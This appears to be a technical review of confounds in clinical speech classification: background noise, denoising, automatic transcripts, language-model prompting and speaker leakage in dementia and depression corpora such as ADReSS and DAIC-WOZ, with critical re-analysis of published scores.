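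Classifying only the silence in NeuroVoz recordings gave scores of 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as classifying the whole recordings, although the dataset's creators report recording everyone with the same equipment under the same conditions. Denoising reduced the silence scores to between 0.48 and 0.62 and left the whole-recording scores almost unchanged. Background noise may have differed between patients and controls anyway, or the "silence" may contain speech. Jouaiti and Ma used a detector that initially counts a sound as speech only if it is at least 80% confident, so it may have missed some of the patients' quieter speech.

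UCLASS has no healthy speakers, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict where each recording took place, for example in a clinic or at University College London. It reached 0.89 from silence alone. The experiment did not test stuttering detection, but it shows that a recording's background can identify the site. A classifier could therefore score well on a corpus with patients from one site and controls from another without detecting any illness.

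### Cleaning as a choice that changes the score

Denoising and volume scaling lowered the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' model by 15 points on whole Pitt recordings and by 36 points on silence, with the same encoder, participants and training settings. Most papers describe preprocessing in a sentence or two, but both drops were larger than the roughly 6-point gap between BERT and the winning system on ADReSS.

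Liu and colleagues' denoiser estimates a noise level for each frequency band and turns down any sound below it. They then scale the whole file so that its loudest moment reaches the maximum level. Because they applied both steps together, their results don't show how much each contributed. Cleaning hardly changed the scores on the Mandarin recordings, which they take as a sign that cleaning does not destroy useful information.

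Sun and colleagues are less confident about denoising. Their best classifier on the Lu corpus was trained on Pitt recordings that had not been denoised, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.745. They then tried five denoisers. Using the same denoiser on the training and test recordings worked better than denoising only the training recordings, but neither matched the result without denoising. This is surprising if Pitt's noise reveals the diagnosis, since a classifier that relied on that noise should do badly on Lu. Their classifier kept its encoder frozen and scored about the same on noisy and denoised Pitt recordings, so it may have used the noise less than Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned model did. A silence test on Lu would show whether its noise is related to the diagnosis.

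A classifier can still learn the recording conditions when its encoder is frozen, though. In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) deliberately created this confound in clean Spanish recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 controls. They added similar but different background noises to the two groups, such as a kitchen for one and a living room for the other. With the speech 20 decibels above the noise, a convolutional network scored 99.9% on noisy test recordings and 54.1% on clean ones. A classifier on a frozen wav2vec 2.0 scored 98.1% on the noisy recordings and 70.3% on the clean ones.

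Their remedy is to add noise instead of removing it. Each control's recording receives noise from a patient's recording, and each patient's recording receives noise from a control's, so that both groups contain both noises. The volume of the added noise has to be right, or its level would still distinguish the groups. For a control, the formula is:

new recording = control's recording + α × patient's noise
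α = √(power of the control's speech / power of the patient's speech)

If the control's speech has four times the power of the patient's, α is 2. The added noise is then four times as powerful, which keeps the speech-to-noise ratio the same as in the patient's recording. When Amiri and Kodrasi used the exact noise they had added, the frozen-encoder classifier scored 78.0% on noisy and 77.5% on clean recordings, so the shortcut was gone. Researchers with a real corpus have to estimate the noise from the gaps between words. With noise estimated this way, the classifier scored 86.3% on noisy and 77.3% on clean recordings, so some of the shortcut remained.

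Denoising can also leave traces that reveal the class. Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, gave each of four emotions in a speech corpus a different background noise. A classifier trained and tested on the clean originals got 59.3%, while one trained and tested on recordings cleaned by a neural speech enhancer got as much as 85.4%. The extra accuracy could only have come from traces of the noise or from distortions that the enhancer introduced. Mixing every class's noise into every recording closed the gap between noisy and clean test recordings at 20 decibels (48.0% and 47.8%), but accuracy was about 11 points lower than with training on clean speech. This study classified emotions, but a denoiser could leave the same kind of trace in a clinical corpus, so it makes sense to repeat the silence test after cleaning, as Liu and colleagues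 did.

### When the clue is in the voice

The silence test cannot detect a confound that affects how people sound when they speak. The largest example is the attempt to detect COVID-19 from voices and coughs. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported promising results, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) evaluated this approach on 67,842 people in the UK, of whom 23,514 had tested positive in a laboratory. Volunteers read a sentence aloud, exhaled sharply and coughed. On a random split of people, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.846.

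Recruitment explains most of this. Many people came through the national testing service, where most took a test because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population. As a result, 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. Asking people whether they had any symptoms would give an AUC of about 0.85 in this group, the same as the classifier's.

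To remove this difference, Coppock and colleagues built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each in every combination of recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six items about symptoms and respiratory health, such as a cough or a sore throat. The AUC fell to 0.619, with an interval of 0.594 to 0.644. Also training on matched people raised it only to 0.635. Unmeasured confounds may explain some of the remaining performance, although their tests of this were inconclusive. They had cut the silence out of the recordings before training this classifier, so it relied on the voices and coughs.

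Coppock and colleagues defend matching on symptoms, even though COVID-19 does cause coughs and a classifier that detects them is detecting an effect of the disease. They argue that people can report a cough themselves, so a recording is useful only if it adds something. In their simulation of a general population where 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the audio classifier had an AUC of 0.733, lower than the 0.757 of a model using only symptoms and personal details. Combining the two raised the AUC slightly, to 0.787.

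Transcripts contain no room noise, but they can have confounds too. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, fine-tuned BERT on Pitt transcripts and found that it detected dementia better in one gender than the other, even after they balanced the data. They then trained a second copy of BERT to predict gender and set to zero the weights in the dementia model that had changed most in the gender model. This made the error rates for men and women more similar but slightly reduced accuracy.

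Some newer corpora avoid these problems at the recording stage. For *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a German collection from several clinics, every site used the same iPad model and app. In *Reading between the Lines* (2026), the controls came from the same clinic as the patients and had gone through the same dementia screening, and everyone wore a surgical mask. People found healthy after screening at a clinic are probably harder to tell from patients than healthy volunteers are. Scores on such a corpus may well be lower, but these are the people a clinic would need to tell apart.

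## Automatic transcripts and language models for dementia detection

ADReSS provides manual transcripts, but a clinic would use a speech recogniser. Transcription then becomes another preprocessing step that, like denoising, changes the classifier's input.

### What a recogniser leaves out

DementiaBank's manual transcripts use CHAT, a notation that records how people spoke as well as what they said. Sweidan, El-Yacoubi and Semmar (2025), in *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection*, chose these transcripts because speech recognisers often drop or tidy up pauses, repeated words, unfinished words and fillers such as "uh". Recognisers can also add words that nobody said.

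Suppose someone says "the boy is is uh getting a a cookie" and the recogniser writes "the boy is getting a cookie". Researchers measure such differences with the word error rate:

word error rate = (replaced + missing + added words) / words in the manual transcript

Three of the nine words are missing, so the error rate is 33%. The automatic transcript describes the picture equally well but leaves out the hesitation. People with dementia tend to repeat themselves and search for words, so this omission removes some of the evidence the classifier could use. *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova, 2019) added artificial errors to transcripts and found that missing words harmed dementia detection the most.

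The error rate also depends on the diagnosis. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, the error rates of three recognisers were lowest for healthy people, higher for people with mild cognitive impairment and highest for people with dementia. A classifier may therefore benefit from the errors. But a bad microphone also causes errors, and a classifier can't separate the two causes.

### Poor transcripts, similar scores

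Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, trained a classifier on BERT embeddings of the manual ADReSS transcripts and tested it on both manual and automatic ones. The automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 33.9%, yet the classifier got 42 of the 48 test participants right with either kind. But switching from manual to automatic transcripts changed the results for eight people, seven of them from "healthy" to "patient", so sensitivity rose from 0.83 to 0.96 and specificity fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

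Among the 40 people whose results did not change, 60% of the errors were in common words like "the" and "and". The error rate for words naming things in the picture, such as "cookie" and "sink", was only 14.3%. Kang and colleagues had adapted their recogniser to Pitt recordings, which contain many of those picture words, so a recogniser without that adaptation might miss more of them.

In *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), the group that classified silences in the Pitt corpus, tested how the choice of speech recogniser affects dementia detection. They ran 18 recognisers on ADReSS, both as released and after further training on other DementiaBank recordings. The 36 sets of transcripts had word error rates from 26% to 69%. A classifier using BERT embeddings averaged 81.7% accuracy on the manual transcripts. It scored higher on seven of the automatic sets, the same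 on two and lower on 27. Its accuracy was 79.2% on the set with the lowest error rate and still 75.8% on one with an error rate of 68.5%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that recognition errors provide useful cues, because patients' automatic transcripts were shorter and had more repetitions than the manual ones. But the best automatic set, which scored 84.6%, led by between one and two people out of 48, and it was the best of 36 on the test set. The results are better evidence that errors do limited harm than that they help.

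Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, preferred automatic transcripts for LEADS, a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease, because they seemed to contain more information about dementia. With BERT, automatic transcripts gave a higher AUC for separating healthy from impaired people (0.962 against 0.941) but a lower AUC for separating all three diagnostic groups (0.727 against 0.760). Both differences are smaller than the variation between test folds.

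The format of a transcript may matter more than whether a person or software produced it. In *Reading between the Lines*, the language model Mistral rated dementia severity from clinical interviews with an average error of 1.29 points on human transcripts and 1.17 on automatic transcripts with pauses marked.

### Whisper base against Whisper small

*Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (Samanta, 2026) compares two sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recogniser, on the 166 training recordings of ADReSSo (87 patients and 79 controls). Whisper base has 74 million parameters and Whisper small has 244 million. The rest of the pipeline is the same for both. It removes common English words, counts the remaining words and two-word phrases, and gives less weight to those that appear in many transcripts. Logistic regression and a linear support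 vector machine then use these weighted counts to classify the recordings.

Samanta cross-validated each combination by leaving out a fifth of the recordings at a time, and repeated this for five random divisions of the recordings, giving 25 scores per combination. The table shows the average balanced accuracy and Samanta's p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the recognisers were equally good).

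| Classifier | Whisper base | Whisper small | Difference | Samanta's p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.050 | 0.0007 | 0.16 |

Samanta concludes that the quality of the transcripts significantly affects detection, and that it matters more than the choice of classifier, which changed the score by only 0.009 with Whisper small. However, the paired t-test behind these p-values treats the 25 differences as independent, and they are not. They all come from the same 166 people, and the training sets overlap heavily. A common correction is:

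t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences × √(1/25 + 1/4))

The uncorrected formula has only the 1/25. The correction adds the 1/4, which is the number of test people divided by the number of training people. This lowers t from 2.45 to 0.91 for logistic regression and from 3.88 to 1.44 for the support vector machine, and neither difference is significant. Whisper small may still be better, but a gain of roughly four to eight people in 166 doesn't establish that.

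Samanta also did not measure transcript quality. The study has no manual transcripts or word error rates, so "quality" refers to the size of the speech recogniser.

The classifier was probably also using the interviewer's words to some extent, since the pipeline does not remove the interviewer's voice and some of the most influential words resemble the interviewer's prompts. "Window", "sink" and "overflowing" pointed to a healthy speaker, which makes sense because they describe the picture precisely. "Okay", "tell", "going", "tell going" and "going picture" pointed to Alzheimer's disease, and Samanta takes words like these as signs of vague speech. But interviewers usually introduce the task with something like "tell me everything you see going on in this picture". Without the common words, that becomes "tell going picture", which contains both phrases. These words may predict the disease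 because interviewers prompt patients more often, but then the score depends partly on how the interviewer behaves.

Samanta also produced predictions for the 71 official test recordings but did not have the labels to score them. The scripts are "intended for release", but the paper gives no location. Someone could rebuild the pipeline from the published settings, which are simple, but could not check it against the original code. The paper's ROC curve is a reconstruction from the AUC of 0.853, so it adds no information about sensitivity and specificity at each threshold.

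A routine step after transcription can affect accuracy more than the choice of recogniser. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, transcribed ADReSS and ADReSSo with one recogniser and embedded the transcripts with the language model Qwen3. Rescaling each number in the embeddings to a standard range raised accuracy from 68.9% to 85.7% on the 119 test recordings, and adding audio raised it to 92.4%. Huang and colleagues describe the two datasets as having distinct speakers, but many people are in both. Some test speakers were therefore probably in the training data, so the 92.4% may be too high.

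### Sound against text in the PREPARE data

The PREPARE challenge released a larger collection of DementiaBank recordings. *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare 15 speech models with three language models. The study started from the 1,646 training recordings, because the test labels were not public, and excluded those that were not in English, not spontaneous speech or of poor quality. This left 1,189 people: 703 healthy, 81 with mild cognitive impairment and 405 with Alzheimer's disease. No clip was longer than 30 seconds.

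Li and colleagues kept the pretrained models frozen. They averaged each model's output over the clip, added the person's age and sex, and trained a small neural network to choose among the three diagnoses. They repeated this with five random splits of the people, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The AUC here is the average of three AUCs, each comparing one diagnosis with the other two. The table shows some of the results.

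| Input | Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Whisper medium | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| Sound | WavLM large | 0.694 | 0.776 |
| Sound | Whisper tiny | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Sound | wav2vec 2.0 large | 0.642 | 0.694 |
| Sound | Data2Vec base | 0.559 | 0.532 |
| Text | BERT, pauses marked | 0.662 | 0.726 |
| Text | BERT, no pauses | 0.657 | 0.719 |
| None | Always "healthy" | 0.591 | 0.500 |

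Speech models did better than language models, but mainly because of Whisper. Five of the 15 speech models had a lower AUC than BERT with pauses marked. In the study's abstract, the best language model has an accuracy of 0.662 and an AUC of 0.744, but the accuracy comes from Whisper small's transcripts and the AUC from Whisper medium's. Unlike Samanta, Li and colleagues found no consistent gain from the larger recogniser, although they compared a different pair of sizes.

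Marking pauses in the transcript raised accuracy for all three language models and AUC for two of them. It narrowed BERT's gap to Whisper medium only from 0.083 to 0.076, although Li and colleagues say it made text perform as well as audio. Mild cognitive impairment remained hard to detect. Each test set included only about 16 people with the condition, and oversampling this group in training made no meaningful difference.

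The comparison tests two whole pipelines more than it tests text against sound. The text pipeline removed background noise, trimmed the silence at both ends, transcribed the clip, stripped the punctuation and passed the words to BERT, a 2018 model. The sound pipeline did none of this cleaning. If the projects that make up DementiaBank contributed different proportions of patients and controls, the speech models could have used differences in background noise that the text pipeline removed. Nobody has reported a silence test on these clips. Whisper was also trained to transcribe speech, so its embeddings probably contain information about the words as well as the voice.

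The order reverses in Liu and colleagues' study of ADReSS, where the recordings were already clean and the transcripts were manual. BERT scored 81.7% and wav2vec 2.0 scored 77.9%. A fairer test on PREPARE would give both pipelines the same cleaned audio and include manual transcripts and a newer language model. The PREPARE data are available on registration, but Li and colleagues share their code only on request.

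### Asking a language model for the diagnosis

Researchers can also skip the training and ask a language model whether the speaker has dementia. The score then depends on the wording of the question as well as the model. In *CogBench*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models that accept audio the same recordings and automatic transcripts, with four versions of the prompt. The basic version asked for a diagnosis. The others told the model to reason step by step, listed clinical signs to look for, or did both. Each model answered five times per recording, and the most common answer counted. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was always 0.7. The table gives macro F1 on the 71 ADReSSo test recordings for four of the models.

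| Model | Basic | Step by step | Clinical signs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| R1-AQA | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Of the eight models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored lowest with the basic prompt and highest with the combined one. Reporting only the best prompt therefore means selecting the prompt on the test set. R1-AQA's score of 0.33 is what a model would get by calling everyone a patient. Scores also depend on how the answers are counted. With the basic prompt, MiniCPM-o scored 0.57 by majority vote and 0.39 from single answers. On the two Mandarin datasets, where the models had to choose among three diagnoses, no prompt produced a majority-vote score above 0.32, which is about as good as guessing.

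The exact version of the model matters too. Sweidan and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct with the manual ADReSS transcripts and no examples. Version 0.2 got 65% of the test set right and version 0.3 got 54%. Botelho and colleagues had earlier reported about 75% with Mistral, but they counted six answers without a usable diagnosis as "healthy". The gap between 75% and 65% is five people, so that rule alone could explain it. However, Sweidan and colleagues also changed the prompt to make the model choose one diagnosis and give a probability, and every answer was usable.

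They then put labelled transcripts from the training set in the prompt. With 14 patients and 14 controls, version 0.2 reached 82%. But they tried every number of transcripts from 0 to 20 per group and reported the best result on the test set, so some of the gain may be luck.

A model can contain useful information that a prompt does not bring out. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was near chance on ADReSS when they asked it for a diagnosis, but a small classifier trained on its internal representations had an AUC of 0.889. A combination of BERT and Whisper, both much older, did better, at 0.941.

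Finally, a language model's pretraining data may include the test transcripts. TalkBank's *Ground Rules* keep DementiaBank behind a password and forbid including its data in language models. Researchers may upload the data to services like OpenAI's or Google's only with data storage switched off. But *Predicting Early Indicators of Cognitive Decline from Verbal Utterances* (2020), a freely available paper, prints examples of Pitt transcripts next to their diagnoses, so some of the text is public. Outsiders usually can't check what a company's model was trained on. New recordings are safer, such as CIR-E, a new Mandarin set in CogBench with 153 recordings of 54 people. But Feng and colleagues say they are releasing it openly, so later models may be trained on it.

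## Speaker overlap in the DAIC-WOZ depression corpus

The ADReSS datasets have many speakers in common, so a model trained on one and tested on another may recognise people instead of detecting dementia. In 2026, two research groups measured how much such overlap raises scores in depression detection. Each group trained the same models with and without the test speakers in the training data. The larger experiment used DAIC-WOZ, a standard test in the field for nearly a decade.

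### The interviews and the label

DAIC-WOZ is the original version of E-DAIC. "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, a type of experiment in which a hidden person operates a machine that appears to work by itself. Here, someone in another room controls Ellie, the animated interviewer. The *DAIC-WOZ Database* page of USC ICT, the University of Southern California institute that built the corpus, lists 189 interviews of 7 to 33 minutes, with an average of 16. Each participant gave one interview.

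As in E-DAIC, the label is a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more, which 56 of the 189 participants reached. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, explain that such a total is not a diagnosis because the form can't separate symptoms of major depression from similar ones with another cause. They cite an analysis of 42 studies that compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews. At a cut-off of 10, sensitivity and specificity were both 85%. The PHQ-8 probably does about as well, since Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020), in *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, found similar total scores on the two.

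If those figures hold for DAIC-WOZ, they give an estimate of how many participants really had major depression:

true share = (share above the cut-off + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
= (0.296 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.21

About 40 participants would have major depression, 34 of them among the 56 labelled as depressed and 6 among the others. The other 22 labelled as depressed would not have it. A perfect detector of major depression would then match only 85% of the labels, so a model with much higher accuracy must be predicting something other than the diagnosis, possibly the questionnaire score itself, which is a legitimate but different goal.

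Researchers disagree about how to handle self-report labels. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) keeps them but describes the task as screening. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026), a review of 34 studies, excludes datasets labelled only by self-report.

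### One interview becomes many examples

Speech encoders work on short stretches of audio, and 189 interviews are very few for training a neural network, so researchers usually cut each interview into segments. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the interviewer's speech and the silences, then joined every five consecutive participant utterances into one segment. This gave 6,545 segments, about 35 per person, each with its speaker's label.

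Dividing the segments at random puts nearly every speaker in both the training and test sets, so the model can score well by recognising voices. With 80% of segments in the training set, the chance that all 35 segments from one person land there is 0.8 to the power of 35, or about 1 in 2,500.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the illness, so a model tested on a person it has not seen would be right about half the time. But if each person contributes ten measurements and the model trains on nine from each person, it classifies the tenth correctly every time, because nobody else walks at that speed.

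DAIC-WOZ has an official split that prevents speaker overlap. USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, the corpus manual, describes separate lists of participants for training, development and testing. However, the test list in that release gives only each person's number and gender, not their PHQ-8 score. Researchers who wanted labelled test data had a reason to make their own split, and some split the data by segment.

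### Same test, same amount of training

Comparing a random split with a speaker-independent split is not entirely fair, because they can differ in training size and test data. Yeh and colleagues designed their experiment to hold both constant.

They randomly set aside 38 participants with 1,428 segments. Half of each person's segments went into a test set of 714, and the other half was kept for training. The remaining 151 participants had 5,117 segments, which make up the speaker-independent training set. The overlapping training set is the same size but combines 4,403 of those segments with the 714 spare ones from the test speakers, so only 14% of it comes from people in the test set.

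Yeh and colleagues tested three kinds of model. The first applies a linear layer to the averaged output of wav2vec 2.0. The second does the same with XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, and adds 88 hand-designed sound features (eGeMAPS). The third, SLS, learns a weighted mix of all the layers in wav2vec 2.0 instead of using only the last. They ran each model with a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder, and with and without adversarial training, which is meant to keep the model from relying on speaker identity.

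The table gives percentage accuracy on the 714 test segments. The last column shows how often the model identified the speaker when the training data included the test speakers. Random guessing among 38 people would be right 2.6% of the time.

| Model | Encoder | Adversarial training | New speakers | Overlapping speakers | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Frozen | No | 54.06 | 76.75 | 95.94 |
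| wav2vec 2.0 | Frozen | Yes | 57.59 | 75.85 | 93.78 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Fine-tuned | No | 58.74 | 97.65 | 90.95 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Fine-tuned | Yes | 62.36 | 94.78 | 67.25 |
| XLS-R + eGeMAPS | Frozen | No | 57.28 | 62.32 | 8.26 |
| XLS-R + eGeMAPS | Frozen | Yes | 59.38 | 67.09 | 6.16 |
| XLS-R + eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | No | 58.68 | 66.99 | 4.62 |
| XLS-R + eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | Yes | 54.76 | 54.76 | 10.36 |
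| wav2vec 2.0 SLS | Frozen | No | 64.47 | 76.26 | 96.22 |
| wav2vec 2.0 SLS | Frozen | Yes | 55.90 | 79.55 | 89.36 |
| wav2vec 2.0 SLS | Fine-tuned | No | 70.31 | 98.31 | 94.96 |
| wav2vec 2.0 SLS | Fine-tuned | Yes | 66.57 | 96.49 | 88.66 |

The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 scored 97.65% when its training data included other segments from the test speakers and 58.74% when it did not. The small size of the test can't explain this 39-point gap, because both versions were tested on the same segments. Recognising speakers would be enough to produce the higher score. The model identified the speaker in 91% of the segments, and a program that looked up that person's label would get those right, plus about half of the rest by chance, for a total of roughly 95%.

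Yeh and colleagues call this speaker leakage, but the voice may be only part of what leaks. Each participant gave a single interview, so that person's training and test segments also share a microphone position, a room and a day. Jouaiti and Ma found that silence in E-DAIC reveals little about depression, but background noise could still identify an individual recording. Keeping each person on one side of the split addresses both problems, because it also keeps each recording on one side.

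### Does speaker recognition explain the pattern?

Yeh and colleagues conclude that, across all their models, better speaker recognition is associated with more accurate depression detection. The table supports this only when the XLS-R models are included, and these may have trained badly. XLS-R is built much like wav2vec 2.0, so it would be surprising if its embeddings contained almost no information about the speaker.

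Among the eight wav2vec 2.0 rows, better speaker identification did not go with better depression detection. The two models that identified speakers best, at about 96%, both had frozen encoders and reached only 76% to 77% on depression. Their embeddings clearly contained information about identity, but a single linear layer may be too simple to match each of some 189 voices to the right label. Fine-tuning can rearrange the embedding to make this possible, which would explain why it raised scores on the overlapping splits by about 20 points. Fine-tuned models are therefore more exposed to this kind of leakage than linear probes, although the probes also gained from it.

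Adversarial training was supposed to remove the shortcut. It adds a second classifier that tries to name the speaker from the embedding. During training, the signal that would improve this classifier passes back into the encoder with its sign reversed, so the encoder learns to minimise

depression error − λ × speaker error

where λ sets how strongly to penalise information about the speaker. If this works perfectly, the embedding still helps to detect depression but no longer shows who is talking.

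Adversarial training worked poorly here. In the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, speaker identification dropped from 91% to 67%, still about 26 times chance, and depression accuracy on overlapping speakers dropped by only three points. On new speakers, adversarial training helped in three of six comparisons and hurt in the other three, with changes ranging from −8.6 to +3.6 points. When the encoder is frozen, the reversed signal can affect only the small layers added on top, so a large change was unlikely.

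### Scores that cannot both be right

Yeh and colleagues also report a macro F1 for each row, and some of these values are impossible. With two classes, the macro F1 can never be higher than the accuracy. Let c₁ and c₂ be the numbers of correct answers in each class and e the total number of errors. Every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so the F1 of a class with c correct answers is f(c) = 2c / (2c + e). Then:

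macro F1 = [f(c₁) + f(c₂)] / 2 ≤ f((c₁ + c₂) / 2)
f((c₁ + c₂) / 2) = (c₁ + c₂) / (c₁ + c₂ + e) = accuracy

The inequality holds because f rises more and more slowly as c grows, so the average of f at two points can't exceed f at their midpoint.

Six of the 24 results break this rule. The clearest case is the fine-tuned XLS-R model with adversarial training, which has a macro F1 of 0.7077 beside an accuracy of 54.76%, and exactly the same pair for both training sets. These are the numbers a model would get by giving all 714 segments the same label, if 391 of them had that label and the F1 covered only that class:

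accuracy = 391 / 714 = 0.5476
F1 of that class = 2 × 391 / (2 × 391 + 323) = 0.7077

The true macro F1 of such a model is 0.35. The alternative definition of macro F1, which averages precision and sensitivity first, gives the same result, so it can't explain the reported value. The column seems to contain the F1 of one class in at least some rows. The best result on new speakers, SLS with a fine-tuned encoder, is another of the six. Its reported macro F1 is 0.7383, but if that is the F1 of one class, the macro F1 is about 0.70.

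By the same calculation, a program that always chose the more common label would be right on 54.76% of the test segments, a baseline the paper does not report. Fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 scores 58.74%, only four points above this baseline, and the frozen version scores slightly below it. Yeh and colleagues do not report how many of the 38 test speakers are depressed. If "depressed" is the more common label, this group is very different from the full corpus, where 30% of participants are depressed.

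The rows behind the headline result do satisfy the rule, with macro F1 scores of 0.9763 and 0.5624. A smaller oddity is that no whole number of correct segments out of 714 gives either of their reported accuracies, 97.65% and 58.74%. The nearest possible values to 58.74% are 58.68% and 58.82%. Yeh and colleagues may have averaged over several runs or batches without mentioning it, which would hardly affect the gap.

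It is harder to say whether any of the models detects depression in new speakers. Predictions for segments from the same person tend to be right or wrong together, so the 714 test segments are closer to 38 independent cases than to 714. If they are always right or wrong together, the confidence interval around the 70.31% score runs from about 54% to 82% and just includes the baseline. That score is also the highest of twelve on the test set.

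### A second measurement, in English and Mandarin

*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared speaker overlap with another kind of leakage. The study used a logistic regression classifier on frozen embeddings from layer 6 of WavLM Base-Plus, a smaller version of WavLM. The data came from 122 E-DAIC participants and MODMA, a Mandarin corpus of 52 people labelled with the nine-question PHQ-9.

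The other leak comes from scaling each number in the embedding to a standard range, which researchers usually do before training a classifier. If they calculate the average and spread from all the data, a little information about the test set enters the training. The table gives the F1 of the depressed class, followed by the AUC.

| Corpus | No leakage | Scaling leakage only | Speaker leakage only |
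|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC (English) | 0.481 / 0.643 | 0.481 / 0.643 | 0.747 / 0.888 |
| MODMA (Mandarin) | 0.628 / 0.706 | 0.628 / 0.706 | 0.856 / 0.933 |

Sharing speakers between the training and test sets raised the F1 by 0.23 in Mandarin and 0.27 in English, whereas scaling on all the data changed it by less than 0.001. Scaling leakage is still worth avoiding, but it can't explain a suspiciously high score in a setup like this one.

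The speaker effect here probably comes partly from overlapping audio, not only from the model recognising voices. Pattanayak and colleagues cut the audio into 3-second pieces starting 1.5 seconds apart, so each piece shares half its audio with each neighbour. If a random split puts 80% of the pieces in the training set, both neighbours of a test piece are there 64% of the time. In those cases, the model has already trained on all the audio in the test piece. The segments in Yeh and colleagues' experiment do not overlap in this way.

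The size of the inflation also depends on which baseline without speaker overlap is used. In another analysis in the same paper, the same layer and classifier scored an F1 of 0.463 rather than 0.628 on ten held-out Mandarin speakers, and 0.638 rather than 0.481 in English. Measured from these baselines, speaker leakage adds 0.39 in Mandarin but only 0.11 in English. Leakage raises F1 in every comparison, but with so few speakers the exact amount is uncertain.

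An F1 of 0.628 is also weak evidence that the classifier learned something. Of the 52 people in MODMA, 23 are depressed, so a program that called everyone depressed would have an F1 of about 0.61 if each person contributed equally. The AUC of 0.706 is better evidence, since the same program would get 0.5.

### When a model may know the speaker

In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues' *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), a published debate about the walking-speed paper, Little argues that leaving whole people out of training, as a speaker-independent split does, can make a model look worse than it is. If people differ a lot, the training data may lack the pattern needed for the person left out.

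Saeb and colleagues reply that a clinic diagnosing a new patient faces this same difficulty, so the test should include it. This seems right for diagnosis, but Little's point does affect how to read the 58.74% accuracy, which came from training on 151 people and could rise with thousands. He suggests running both kinds of split and treating a large gap between the results as a sign that the model relies on identity. Yeh and colleagues ran essentially this experiment.

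Overlap is legitimate when a clinic already knows the patient and wants to find out whether they are getting better or worse. Berisha and Liss (2024), in *Responsible development of clinical speech AI*, give the example of adjusting the dose of a Parkinson's drug as speech changes. The clinic would have the patient's earlier recordings, so a model may train on them. A random split is still wrong because, as Saeb and colleagues note, it would let the model train on recordings made after the one it is tested on. Varoquaux recommends leaving out each person's future measurements instead.

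Yeh and colleagues say their overlapping condition simulates "repeated diagnosis", but the training and test halves of a test speaker's segments come from the same interview and have the same PHQ-8 score. A model can always predict that score by recognising the speaker, so researchers can't use DAIC-WOZ to test monitoring, however they divide it.

A proper test would need several recordings of each person over weeks or months, with a new symptom score each time. The model would train on the earlier recordings and predict the later scores. It would also have to beat a program that repeats each person's last known label. If 80 of 100 patients stay the same between visits, that program is 80% accurate without using the audio. Accuracy on the patients who change matters most, and measuring it well requires many of them in the test.

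Another option is to record every patient in both states. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) describes a study that compared the speech of 50 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease during and after a flare-up, with a reported accuracy of 84%. If each person contributes equally to both classes, knowing who is speaking doesn't help tell the classes apart.

There is some evidence that following a person over time works better than judging a single recording. In *Continuous Telemonitoring of Heart Failure using Personalised Speech Dynamics* (2026), a neural network reached 69.3% accuracy with recordings from single visits and 81.8% with a method that used several visits per patient.

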